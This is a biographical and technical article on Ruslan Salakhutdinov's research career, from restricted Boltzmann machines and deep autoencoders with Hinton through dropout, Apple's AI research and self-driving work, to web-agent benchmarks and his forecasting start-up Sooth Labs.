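# Ruslan Salakhutdinov: his career and research, from Hinton's laboratory to AI agents

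## Doctorate with Geoffrey Hinton and postdoctoral work at MIT, 2001 to 2011

Ruslan (Russ) Salakhutdinov is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, especially neural networks with many layers. He is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he holds one of three endowed chairs funded by the health system UPMC, as announced in Rea and Spice's *Salakhutdinov, Roeder and Wasserman Receive UPMC Professorships To Help Shape the Future* (2017). He is also a co-founder of Sooth Labs, which builds AI models to help businesses forecast geopolitical and market events, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). Senkut and Haskaraman, partners at its lead investor, Felicis Ventures, describe him as one of its two founders. He was previously Apple's first director of AI research and a vice president of research at Meta.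 He became known as a doctoral student of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto for his work on generative models, which learn the distribution of the data and so can produce or complete examples as well as label them.

### The way to the doctorate

Salakhutdinov took his master's degree at Toronto between 2001 and 2003. Sam Roweis, a machine learning researcher who later moved to New York University, supervised his thesis, *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Learning*, and lists it on NYU's *Students, Postdocs and Other Collaborators* page. Three 2003 conference papers on Salakhutdinov's University of Toronto publication list come from the same project. They study the speed and convergence of expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting models with hidden variables, and of related methods.

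He then went to work in finance, unsure whether he wanted a doctorate. On his way to the office one morning he ran into Hinton, who said he had a terrific idea and took him along to hear it. The idea was a quick way to train Boltzmann machines. Salakhutdinov has said that he didn't understand much of it at the time, but that it excited him. The usual date for this meeting, 2004, comes from the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. But Salakhutdinov has said he started the doctorate within three months of the meeting, and he started in September 2005, which points to the summer of 2005. By then he and Hinton had already published a conference paper together, *Neighbourhood Component Analysis*, in 2004.

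Salakhutdinov finished his doctorate in August 2009. Roweis's page lists Roweis and Hinton as joint advisers and Michael Jordan of Berkeley as external examiner. Hinton's own University of Toronto list, *Geoffrey Hinton's former PhD students*, shows no co-adviser for Salakhutdinov, although it lists Roweis as co-adviser for another student of the same year.

### What a neural network learns, and why depth was a problem

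A neural network has layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, which in this period usually squeezed the total into the range from 0 to 1. Learning means finding good values for the weights and biases. To train a network to recognize handwritten digits, a programmer feeds it an image, compares its output with the right answer, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation finds those directions by starting from the error at the output and using the chain rule of calculus to work out, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed.

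The procedure works in principle for any number of layers, but Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) explained in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* that in practice the result depended on the starting weights. Large random weights usually led to a poor solution that small steps could not improve. With small weights, the error signal had almost vanished by the time it reached the early layers, so those layers hardly changed. The slope of the squashing curve is never more than 0.25, so with weights of 0.5 a signal travelling back along a single path shrinks to at most an eighth of its size at each layer, and to at most about four millionths after six layers.

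Friends of Salakhutdinov's who specialised in optimisation told him that problems of this kind, with many separate valleys in the error surface, could not be solved. He has said that people in Hinton's laboratory never cared much about the objection and looked for something that gave interesting results.

### The restricted Boltzmann machine

The laboratory tried to find good starting weights without any labels, one layer at a time, with an older type of network. Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann Machines*, defines a Boltzmann machine as a network of symmetrically connected units that "make stochastic decisions about whether to be on or off". Its visible units hold the data, such as the pixels of an image, and its hidden units come to represent features of the data. Hinton adds that learning is very slow when there are many layers of features. The restricted Boltzmann machine has only two layers,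 and Nobel Prize's *Different types of network* (2024) illustrates that units in the same layer are not connected. Once the visible units have their values, the hidden units no longer depend on each other, so a computer can update all of them in one step.

Every joint setting of the visible units v and the hidden units h has an energy:

E(v, h) = − Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

Here vᵢ and hⱼ are 0 or 1, the b terms are the biases, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j. In his Nobel lecture slides, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) explains energy more simply for the closely related Hopfield network. The "goodness" of a setting is the sum of the weights between all pairs of active units, and the energy is minus the goodness. Settings with lower energy are more probable. The probability of an image is proportional to the sum of e^(−E) over all possible settings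 of the hidden units. Calculating the probability requires dividing this sum by the partition function, which is the total of these sums over every possible image. There are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 784 pixels.

The probability that a hidden unit switches on is easy to compute by comparison:

p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose two visible units are on, their weights to a hidden unit are 1 and 0.5, and the hidden unit's bias is −0.5. The total input is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the hidden unit switches on about 73% of the time.

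Contrastive divergence, a method that Hinton published in 2002, trains the machine without the partition function. The program sets the visible units to a training image and samples the hidden units with the formula above. It then runs the connections in the other direction, so that the hidden units produce a reconstruction of the image, and finally updates the hidden units once more from the reconstruction. Each weight changes by

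Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

where the angle brackets stand for the fraction of cases in which both units are on, and ε is the learning rate. If the two units are on together in 0.73 of cases with real data and in 0.50 with reconstructions, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.023, so a weight of 1 becomes 1.023. The first term lowers the energy of the training image. The second raises the energy of similar images that the machine makes up for itself, and when the made-up images have the same statistics as the real ones, the terms cancel.

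The rule only approximates the true gradient of the data's probability. An exact version would have to go back and forth between the layers until the machine settled into its long-run distribution, which Hinton and Salakhutdinov describe as much slower and much noisier. They add that the machine may turn one image into another instead of copying each one well, as long as each image occurs as often among the made-up images as it does in the training set.

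### The 2006 paper in *Science*

Hinton and Salakhutdinov used these machines to build autoencoders, which are networks with a narrow middle layer. The first half, the encoder, compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the second half, the decoder, rebuilds the input from the code. The standard tool for such compression was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and describes each example by its position along them. Unlike PCA, a deep autoencoder is not limited to straight-line directions, but nobody had a reliable way to train one.

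They trained the network in three stages. In the first, called pre-training, they trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on the data, used the activities of its hidden units as the data for a second machine, and repeated the process up the stack. Next they "unrolled" the stack, using the weights of all the machines in order as the encoder and the same weights in reverse order as the decoder. Finally, they replaced the random on-off units with units that output probabilities and ran backpropagation through the whole network to make the output match the input as closely as possible. During this last stage, the encoder and decoder weights no longer had to match.

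The theoretical argument for stacking was that each extra layer improves a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training data, provided that the layers do not get smaller and the new weights start from the right values. An autoencoder's layers have to get smaller towards the middle, so the guarantee does not cover the networks in the paper. Hinton and Salakhutdinov acknowledged this, and their case for the method was empirical.

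Their first test used artificial images of curves. Three random points in the plane determined each curve, so six numbers could describe an image of 784 pixels. The encoder's layers narrowed from 784 units through 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 to 6. The second test used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and the third used patches of faces. The table gives the average squared error per test image. "Logistic PCA" is a variant of PCA better suited to pixels that are nearly all black or white.

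| Images | Numbers in the code | Deep autoencoder | Logistic PCA | Standard PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 6 | 1.44 | 7.64 | 5.90 (with 18 numbers) |
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 3.00 | 8.01 | 13.87 |
| Face patches | 30 | 126 | not given | 135 |

On the curves, the autoencoder had a lower error than standard PCA while using a third as many numbers. It also beat logistic PCA with 18 numbers, whose error was 2.45. On faces, its margin was only about 7%, but Hinton and Salakhutdinov argue that squared error understates the difference because it gives little weight to the fine detail that people notice in a face. They made 165,600 patches by rotating, scaling and cropping 400 photographs of forty people. The test was fairly strict because ten of those people appeared only in the test set.

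They also trained an autoencoder on newswire stories. For each of 804,414 Reuters stories, it compressed the frequencies of the 2,000 most common word stems into a code of ten numbers. Stories with similar codes were more often on similar topics than stories matched by latent semantic analysis, a well-known retrieval method based on PCA.

On the curves, the deep autoencoder improved rapidly with pre-training, but without it the same network still produced only the average of the training images after hundreds of passes through the data. A shallow autoencoder with one hidden layer between the input and the code could learn without pre-training, but much more slowly. Changing the learning rate and other settings of the pre-training made no significant difference to the final results, so Hinton and Salakhutdinov concluded that the exact weights were unimportant as long as they lay in a good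 region. Deep autoencoders did better than shallow ones with the same number of weights, but this advantage disappeared as the number of weights grew.

The paper ended with a test of classification, in which a pre-trained network misread 1.2% of the MNIST test digits. The error rate was 1.4% for support vector machines, a leading method of the day, and 1.6% for the best published network trained by backpropagation from random weights. All three results are for a version of the task that scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way, so that no method can use their layout. The pre-trained network was also much larger than the randomly initialized one, with three hidden layers instead of one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pre-training from that of size. Hinton and Salakhutdinov argued that pre-training makes the larger network usable by reducing overfitting, because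 most of the information in the weights comes from the images and the labels only adjust it.

Salakhutdinov was in his first year as a doctoral student. He recalls that he and Hinton first got the method working on digits, then moved on to faces and documents, and had good results within six or seven months. *Science* received the manuscript in March 2006 and published it in July.

### Film ratings

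The next year Salakhutdinov applied the restricted Boltzmann machine to recommendations. Netflix had released 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 users of 17,770 films for a public competition, and most users had rated only a tiny share of the films. *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Collaborative Filtering* (Salakhutdinov, Mnih and Hinton, 2007) handled the missing ratings by giving each user a separate machine, with visible units only for the films that user had rated. Machines for users who had rated the same film used the same weights for it. The best version also used information about which films a user had rated when Netflix withheld the rating itself, since the choice of films to rate reveals something about a user's taste. It did slightly better than a carefully tuned matrix factorisation, the usual method, which describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers and multiplies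 the lists to predict a rating. More usefully, the two methods made different mistakes, and a weighted combination of several versions of each had an error well over 6% below that of Netflix's own system, whose error was 0.9514 on a scale of one to five stars. Salakhutdinov and Andriy Mnih later wrote two papers on probabilistic forms of matrix factorisation.

### Deep Boltzmann machines

A stack of restricted Boltzmann machines has an odd property, which Salakhutdinov took up towards the end of his doctorate. Although every part of it is a Boltzmann machine, the whole is not. It is a hybrid known as a deep belief net, in which the top two layers influence each other while the connections below them run only downwards. Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2009), in *Deep Boltzmann Machines*, kept the connections symmetric all the way through. With two hidden layers h¹ and h², and leaving out the biases,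 the energy is

E(v, h¹, h²) = − Σᵢⱼ vᵢW¹ᵢⱼh¹ⱼ − Σⱼₘ h¹ⱼW²ⱼₘh²ₘ

and a unit in the first hidden layer switches on with probability

p(h¹ⱼ = 1 | v, h²) = σ(Σᵢ W¹ᵢⱼvᵢ + Σₘ W²ⱼₘh²ₘ)

The difference is the second sum, which makes the unit respond to the more abstract features above it as well as to the image below it. A guess about the whole image can therefore help settle an unclear detail. Salakhutdinov and Hinton expected this to make the model more robust with ambiguous inputs.

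The deep machine is harder to train, however. As before, the learning rule takes an average computed with the data in place and subtracts an average over what the model does by itself. In the restricted machine, the average with the data is easy to compute because the hidden units are independent given the image. In the deep machine they are not, and the paper uses a different approximation for each average.

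The learning rule takes an average computed with the training data in place and subtracts an average computed from the model's own behaviour. For the first, the program uses a mean-field method. It gives each hidden unit a probability of being on instead of a definite state, then repeatedly recomputes every probability from the others until the values stop changing. This works well if an input has one best interpretation, which the authors thought likely for pictures and speech. For the second average, they ran 100 simulated samples, called "fantasy particles", that carried on from one weight update to the next without a restart. Such samples stay close to the model's current distribution as long as the weights change slowly. The mean-field method is unsuitable for the second average because the rule subtracts it, so learning would change the weights in a way that made the approximation worse.

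Salakhutdinov and Hinton still needed pre-training to get a good model of the digits with the deep machine, but they had to modify it. The second hidden layer gets its information about the image through the first, so if the first layer adds up full-strength input from both the image and the second layer, it counts the same evidence twice. They therefore trained the bottom machine with two copies of the image and the top machine with two copies of its hidden units, and removed the extra copies when they joined the machines. The image and the second layer then each supply about half of the first layer's input.

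After a final round of backpropagation with labels, the machine with two hidden layers misclassified 95 of the 10,000 MNIST test images (0.95%), compared with 120 for the deep belief net. To the authors' knowledge, 0.95% was the best published result on the scrambled-pixel version of the task. Adding a third hidden layer raised the error slightly, to 1.01%.

NORB was a harder test. It consists of stereo photographs of toy animals, people, cars, trucks and planes, with different toys for training and testing. The error was 10.8%, slightly below the 11.6% of support vector machines. It fell to 7.2% when Salakhutdinov and Hinton added more than a million unlabelled, shifted copies of the training pictures, while still using only the 24,300 labelled originals for the last step. This second result is better evidence for generative learning because the gain came from unlabelled data, although new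 pictures would have been a stronger test than shifted copies.

The thesis, *Learning Deep Generative Models*, followed in September 2009. Its stated aim was to show that generative models with many layers and millions of parameters can learn efficiently, and that their learned features are useful in applications.

### MIT, and the end of layer-by-layer training

From 2009 to 2011 Salakhutdinov was a postdoctoral associate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences and the Computer Science and AI Laboratory, according to the University of Toronto's *Brief Biosketch*. There he began working with Brenden Lake and Josh Tenenbaum on learning from a single example, but he still put much of his effort into reducing the computation needed to run the deep Boltzmann machine. A technical report, *An Efficient Learning Procedure for Deep Boltzmann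 Machines* (Salakhutdinov and Hinton, 2010), continued the work of the year before. In *Efficient Learning of Deep Boltzmann Machines* (2010), Salakhutdinov and Larochelle reduced the computation needed to infer the hidden units for a given image to at most three times that of a deep belief net.

The need for a separate pre-training pass remained a weakness. Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012) noted in *Joint Training of Deep Boltzmann Machines for Classification* that existing methods either required this pass or classified poorly, and they proposed training all the layers together. A later version of their method beat the 2009 results on both MNIST and NORB.

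By that time the field was losing interest in pre-training of this kind. While he was at Apple, Salakhutdinov explained the change in an interview with Andrew Ng, a fellow deep learning researcher. He said that around 2009 and 2010 researchers began to run neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), and found that plain backpropagation through the whole network, without any Boltzmann machines, worked as well or better. In 2004 or 2005 the same experiment would have taken months on ordinary processors. Speed is probably not the whole explanation, since the deep autoencoder of 2006 had made no progress when trained from random weights. Still, the 2006 paper had named three conditions for deep autoencoders to succeed: fast computers, large data sets and good initial weights. With much faster computers, researchers could do without the laborious pre-training that had provided those weights.

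In the same interview he maintained that generative pre-training could still help where unlabelled data were plentiful and labels few, and that Boltzmann machines were powerful models which nobody had yet worked out how to use. Training them still depended on long chains of random samples and on approximations such as mean-field, neither of which scales as well as backpropagation. It was also difficult to build in convolution, which applies the same small set of weights across every part of an image. Max Welling and Diederik Kingma had solved the training problem for a related generative model, the variational autoencoder, by rearranging its random steps so that backpropagation could pass through them. Salakhutdinov said there was no such method yet for Boltzmann machines.

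## Professor at Toronto and Carnegie Mellon, and director at Apple, 2011 to 2020

Salakhutdinov returned to the University of Toronto in August 2011 as an assistant professor of computer science and statistics. In February 2016 he moved to Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department, according to INSAIT's *Prof. Russ Salakhutdinov*, and became an associate professor. That October he became Apple's first director of AI research. He kept his university post throughout and left Apple in 2020.

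At Toronto his research spread from generative models into vision, video and language. His University of Toronto biosketch lists grants from the US Office of Naval Research for understanding scenes, from Raytheon BBN for analysing video and from Samsung for recognising faces. He kept working on Boltzmann machines for a time, and in 2012 he and his student Nitish Srivastava published one that modelled images and text together. But three of his best-known papers from these years used other methods, and he was not the first author of any of them.

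### Dropout

A large neural network can overfit, meaning it fits accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Averaging the predictions of many different networks reduces overfitting, but training many large networks takes a lot of computation. Dropout gives much of the same benefit with a single network. Srivastava, Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Salakhutdinov described it in full in *Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting* (2014), two years after a shorter preprint by the same five.

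For every training example, the program randomly switches off some of the network's units. Each unit stays on with probability p, typically 0.5 for hidden units and about 0.8 for inputs. Backpropagation adjusts the weights of the units that remain, and the next example gets a new random selection. Because any of its neighbours may be missing, a unit is most useful if it learns a feature that works with many different combinations of other units.

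During testing, all the units stay on and the program multiplies each weight by p. Suppose four units, each with an output of 1, feed another unit through weights of 0.5, and p is 0.5. In training, an average of two of the four are on, so the total input averages 1. With all four on, the input would be 2, but halving the weights to 0.25 brings it back to 1. A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible thinned versions, all sharing the same weights, and the scaled network approximates an average of their predictions.

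On the scrambled-pixel version of MNIST, a dropout network with random starting weights misread 0.95% of the test digits, the same as Salakhutdinov's deep Boltzmann machine of 2009. The network had two hidden layers of 8,192 units and a cap on the size of its weights. It had more than 70 million weights and was trained on only 60,000 images, which would normally lead to severe overfitting. When the team used dropout in the last training stage of a pre-trained deep Boltzmann machine, the error fell to 0.79%. Pre-training therefore still helped on this test, although a network could now match the old record without it. Dropout also makes a network take two to three times as long to train.

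Salakhutdinov is the last of the five authors on both papers. He and Hinton jointly supervised Srivastava's doctorate, according to the Vector Institute's *Nitish Srivastava*. The dropout patent lists Srivastava, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever as inventors, but not Salakhutdinov, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Nitish Srivastava*. It is fair to call him a co-author of the research, but not the inventor of dropout.

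### Describing images with attention

*Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), a collaboration between Toronto and the University of Montreal, introduced a system that writes a sentence describing a photograph. Kelvin Xu of Montreal was the first author and Salakhutdinov the sixth of eight. Earlier neural captioning systems usually compressed the whole picture into one list of numbers before writing, which could lose details needed for later words. Xu and colleagues' system represented the picture as a 14 by 14 grid of regions, each with its own list of 512 features, and could weight the regions differently for each word.

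The program writes the caption one word at a time. Before word t, a small network compares the features aᵢ of every region i with the current state h of the caption writer and gives the region a score eₜᵢ. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

αₜᵢ = exp(eₜᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₜₖ)

Three regions with scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, would get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the "soft" version, the caption writer receives the weighted average of the features, Σᵢ αₜᵢaᵢ, and backpropagation can train the whole system. In the "hard" version, the program picks a single region at random, using the weights as probabilities. Backpropagation can't pass through a random choice, so the system learns by a form of reinforcement learning, trying different choices and strengthening those that make the correct caption more probable.

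On COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, the soft version scored 23.9 on METEOR, which measures agreement with captions written by people. The best earlier score in the paper's comparison was 20.7. On BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, the hard version scored 25.0, only slightly above the 24.6 of a Google system that combined several networks.

The weights also roughly show which regions influenced each word, including incorrect words. A related project at Toronto did the reverse, generating pictures from captions, including unlikely ones such as toilets in a field. In remarks repeated in the University of Toronto's *Six degrees of separation*, Salakhutdinov said that seeing which words the model attends to, and which it ignores, helps researchers understand why it produces a particular picture.

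### Learning a character from one example

Captioning systems needed many thousands of examples. Salakhutdinov also studied how a machine could learn a new concept from a single example, in work with Brenden Lake and Josh Tenenbaum that he had begun at MIT. Their best-known result is Bayesian Program Learning, which they published in *Science* as *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015).

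Salakhutdinov was the second of three authors on the paper describing this method, though short accounts of his career sometimes credit him alone. Lake was the first author, and the method grew out of his doctoral research at MIT. The University of Toronto publication list also has Lake as first author of the 2011, 2012 and 2013 papers that led up to it, all co-written with Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum.

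The method represents a handwritten character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies how many strokes there are, which simple movements make up each stroke, and how each stroke connects to the earlier ones. For example, a stroke may start at the end of the previous one or branch off from its middle. Running the program produces a drawing, with random variation in the movements and in the size and position of the result. If ψ is the program, θ the details of one particular drawing and I the image, their joint probability is

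P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) P(θ | ψ) P(I | θ)

P(ψ) is the probability of the character, P(θ | ψ) is the probability that a person draws it in a particular way, and P(I | θ) is the probability that this drawing produces the image on the page. The model learns these probabilities from drawings in 30 alphabets. Given one image of an unfamiliar character, it searches for the programs most likely to have produced it. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, it calculates how probable that image is under those programs.

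Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tested the method on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In each trial, people and models had one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, so guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

| Method | One-shot error |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
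| Siamese convolutional network, trained to compare pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% |
| Hierarchical Deep model | 34.8% |

Salakhutdinov had worked on two of the weaker rival models. He had built the Hierarchical Deep model, which puts a layer of learned categories on top of a deep Boltzmann machine, with Tenenbaum and Antonio Torralba. His Toronto colleagues Gregory Koch and Richard Zemel developed the Siamese network, with Salakhutdinov as third author of the paper. The comparison was therefore partly between his own approaches, and the one with the most built-in knowledge about drawing performed best.

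That knowledge was an advantage, since Bayesian Program Learning trained on recordings of the pen's movements, while the neural networks had only the finished images. In a separate test, judges trying to tell the model's characters from people's were right only 52% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. But the method covers only handwritten characters, so its human-level score does not extend to learning concepts in general. Its developers pointed out that even with characters, it misses things that people notice, such as symmetry and parallel lines.

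### The start-up and the move to Apple

Salakhutdinov has said that he came to Apple by selling it a start-up he had built with students. The company was almost certainly Perceptual Machines. *Ruslan Salakhutdinov*, a page on the AI tools directory AI Tool Guru, names him as a co-founder and Apple as the buyer. The page is a weak source by itself, but records from two of his students are consistent with it. Charlie Tang's CV, on a University of Toronto website, lists him as co-founder of Perceptual Machines, a deep learning company for autonomous systems, from May 2015 to January 2017. Srivastava's Vector Institute biography says that Apple acquired a company he founded, which specialised in perception for autonomous vehicles, but doesn't name it. Salakhutdinov's page *My Group* confirms that he co-supervised both men's doctorates.

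The date and price of the sale are not public. Tang's CV also lists him as working at Apple from July 2015, which overlaps with his time at the start-up and is more than a year before Salakhutdinov's appointment. IBTimes UK's *Apple hires its first director of AI research to boost machine learning* (2016) listed Apple's recent purchases of machine learning companies as Perceptio, Turi and Tuplejump. Perceptio was a different company from the start-up, despite the similar name.

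Salakhutdinov announced the Apple job on Twitter on 17 October 2016 and linked to vacancies on his team. Four days later he lectured at Princeton on models that combine images with text. In an interview with Andrew Ng for the series *Heroes of Deep Learning*, he said that a university offers more freedom to work on long-term problems, while a company has far more computing power and can bring a new technology to millions of users.

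### Apple's secrecy

Apple was known for not letting its scientists publish, which concerned many of the researchers who congratulated him on Twitter. Jason Yosinski, a deep learning researcher, asked whether the appointment would change that. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that if it did not, "their gain is the world's loss", in a post reproduced in Vanian's *Apple Just Hired This Artificial Intelligence Expert* (2016). Cult of Mac reported that Zemel, Salakhutdinov's co-author on the captioning paper, called Apple "off the scale in terms of secrecy".

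Apple's secrecy was also a business problem. Business Insider (2016) quoted Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, as saying that scientists build their careers on the influence of their ideas, so an employer who forbids them to discuss their work ruins their careers. His laboratory required its researchers to publish.

On 6 December 2016, at the NIPS machine learning conference in Barcelona, Salakhutdinov announced that Apple would start publishing research and talking more with academics. The aim was to attract and keep talented researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research in bid to attract* (2016). TOP500 described the setting as an invitation-only meeting, whose slides the news site Quartz later obtained. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) asked whether Apple would publish many of its findings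 or only those it considered safe to disclose.

A paper followed within weeks. Reisinger's *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* (2016) identifies Ashish Shrivastava as the lead researcher, and Salakhutdinov was not an author. Apple's paper addressed a shortage of labelled photographs. Computer graphics can produce pictures of eyes, for example, with the direction of gaze known exactly, but a network trained on them may fail on real photographs because the generated pictures look artificial. Shrivastava and colleagues trained one network to make these pictures more realistic without changing the direction of gaze, and a second network to distinguish the results from real photographs. The first network improved by learning to produce pictures that the second classified as real.

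In July 2017 Salakhutdinov announced the Apple Machine Learning Journal, a website where Apple's engineers described their work, as Vanian reported in *Apple Just Got More Public About Its Artificial Intelligence Plans* (2017). Apple had submitted the Shrivastava paper on 15 November 2016, four weeks after Salakhutdinov announced his job, so the research must have started before he arrived. He was the public face of the new policy, but it is unclear how much of it was his doing.

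### Self-driving research

Most of what he disclosed about his team's projects came in a talk at the next NIPS conference, in December 2017, and concerned self-driving vehicles. One project used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Two Apple researchers, Yin Zhou and Oncel Tuzel, had published the details a month earlier in a paper on a system called VoxelNet. The system divides the space around the car into small boxes, learns a summary of the laser points in each box, and uses the summaries to locate cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

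He also spoke about work that Apple had not published. One camera system could recognise objects through a lens covered in raindrops and detect pedestrians partly hidden behind parked cars. AppleInsider reported him as saying that five years earlier he would have been very sceptical that this was possible. Other projects built detailed three-dimensional city maps and used simultaneous localisation and mapping, a technique in which a moving machine maps its surroundings while working out its own position on the map.

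Salakhutdinov's talk did not cover the scale or timetable of any Apple car project, as NDTV noted, or how the research fitted into it. iPhone in Canada's *Apple’s AI Chief Reveals More Details on Self-Driving Vehicle Technology* (2017) adds that he did not explain how far Apple was using the techniques. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Apple had cancelled its car project without releasing a vehicle.

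Two papers from 2019 are better evidence of Salakhutdinov's own part, because he wrote both with Tang. *Multiple Futures Prediction* presents a model that forecasts the movements of all the vehicles in a scene together. The model predicts several distinct futures and gives each a probability, because a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, and no driver would take the average of the two paths. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, written with Jian Zhang, applies reinforcement learning to simulated driving. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average outcome, so a system that occasionally crashes can still score well if most of its journeys are fast. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov instead maximised the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. A smaller share makes the driving more cautious, and the cautious versions coped better when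 the researchers changed the conditions of the simulation.

He also shares patents with Tang and other Apple researchers. Patent Leaderboard lists him as a co-inventor on one for processing three-dimensional data with capsule networks, a type of neural network that groups its units. A patent doesn't show that Apple used the idea in a product, and no public evidence connects his work with a particular iPhone or Siri feature. At a conference in March 2017, he avoided talking about how Apple used AI in its products, according to Vanian's *Apple’s Artificial Intelligence Guru Talks About a Sci-Fi Future* (2017).

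### Research interests in 2017

In the interview with Ng, he said the field should pursue learning from unlabelled data, deep reinforcement learning, reasoning over language, and learning from few examples.

Salakhutdinov had studied learning from unlabelled data since his doctorate. He said companies had huge amounts of it but still paid for labelling because nobody had worked out how to use the rest. His group already had a partial solution for text. *Skip-Thought Vectors* (2015), with Ryan Kiros as first author, trained a network on books by having it predict the sentences before and after a given one, so the text itself served as the labels. In 2019 he and his Carnegie Mellon colleagues took training on unlabelled text much further with the language models Transformer-XL and XLNet.

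He was still interested in learning from few examples, as in his work with Lake, but he now described the aim more broadly, as using what a system has already learned about the world to solve a new task quickly. *Actor-Mimic* (2016), by Emilio Parisotto, Jimmy Ba and Salakhutdinov, had tried this with video games. The researchers trained one network to imitate several expert networks, each for a different Atari game. This training then helped the network learn some new games faster.

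Deep reinforcement learning led most directly to agents, since it trains a system through the results of its own actions. At the March 2017 conference, Salakhutdinov described software that played the video game Doom. It had learned to shoot accurately and to duck, but it remembered the layout of a maze poorly and so could not plan. He and Parisotto gave such a player a memory arranged like a map, which stored what it saw at each location. In their test, a red or green torch near the start showed which of two towers was correct. The trained player could find the correct tower, and if it reached the wrong one first, it could still recall the torch's colour and turn back. But Vanian reports that Salakhutdinov called the technology "very brittle" and said it took a long time and a lot of computing power to train.

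The player in that maze took its goal from a colour, but an agent would be more useful if it could reason over language and take its goal from a sentence. At Carnegie Mellon, Salakhutdinov had worked with Bhuwan Dhingra and others on a system that answered questions about a text. It multiplied its representation of each word by a representation of the question, which strengthened the features relevant to the answer. In June 2017, he and four colleagues, led by Devendra Chaplot, used the same kind of multiplication for a player in the game Doom. The player received a written instruction, such as to go to the green torch, which strengthened the matching features in its view of the room. It learned to follow such instructions by reinforcement learning, including some combinations of words that were not in its training.

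## Agents, Meta and Sooth Labs, 2020 to 2026

After Salakhutdinov left Apple in 2020, his group at Carnegie Mellon moved from AI that plays video games to agents that use websites. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. A web agent works in a browser, and a computer-use agent can operate a whole computer. At each step, a language model receives a screenshot or the text of a page and chooses an action, such as clicking or typing. A program carries out the action and sends back the new page.

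His group had already worked on one of the skills a web agent needs. *HotpotQA* (2018), which he wrote with Zhilin Yang and others, introduced a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. A system answering them only had to read, but a web agent also has to navigate to the right pages and act on them.

### Web agents in 2024

*VisualWebArena* (2024), with his student Jing Yu Koh as first author, tested agents on 910 tasks in working copies of a classified advertising site, an online shop and a discussion forum. Many tasks depended on pictures, such as finding a product that matched a photograph. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4V, completed 16.4%, while people completed 88.7%.

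Because the researchers controlled the sites, a program could check the result, for instance by looking at what was in the shopping basket. Researchers can also use an automatic check to train an agent, and the check is then called a verifiable reward. But somebody has to write a check for every task.

One weakness of these agents was that they committed to each action as soon as they chose it. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), Koh, Stephen McAleer, Daniel Fried and Salakhutdinov let the agent try several actions before settling on a path. The agent carries out a few of the language model's suggestions, and a second model scores each resulting page by how close it seems to the goal. The agent continues from the highest-scoring page it has not yet explored. Suppose two first clicks lead to pages with scores of 0.7 and 0.4. The agent explores the 0.7 page first, but if the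 pages beyond it score only 0.2 and 0.3, it goes back to the 0.4 page. Search raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent on VisualWebArena from 18.9% to 26.4%.

The method is slow, since going back means resetting the site and repeating the earlier actions. It also suits a copy of a website much better than a real one, where an agent can't undo a purchase.

### Meta

By November 2024 Salakhutdinov was a vice president of research in generative AI at Meta, according to his entry in The Org, a directory of company staff. The Vector Institute used the same title when it listed him as a speaker at a 2025 event. His exact starting date is not public. Meta's generative AI group built the company's Llama language models, but neither listing includes the projects he worked on.

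The Org lists his university professorship among his earlier jobs, but the Vector Institute lists it alongside his job at Meta. He had left Meta by April 2026, when Bloomberg described the founders of his new company as former Meta employees. A research paper from that month lists Carnegie Mellon as his only affiliation.

### Sooth Labs

He founded that company, Sooth Labs, in January 2026 with Yaser Sheikh, another former Meta vice president and a member of Carnegie Mellon's robotics faculty. Senkut and Haskaraman explain how the product works in *Foresight as Infrastructure*. A customer enters a statement that will prove true or false by a certain date, such as "US consumer prices will rise more than 4% year on year at some point in 2026". The system returns a probability and a timeline of the events that lead to it. The customer can then change an assumption, such as whether Iran signs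 a ceasefire, and see how the later probabilities change. The company is starting with financial services, defence and national resilience, where mistakes have the most serious consequences.

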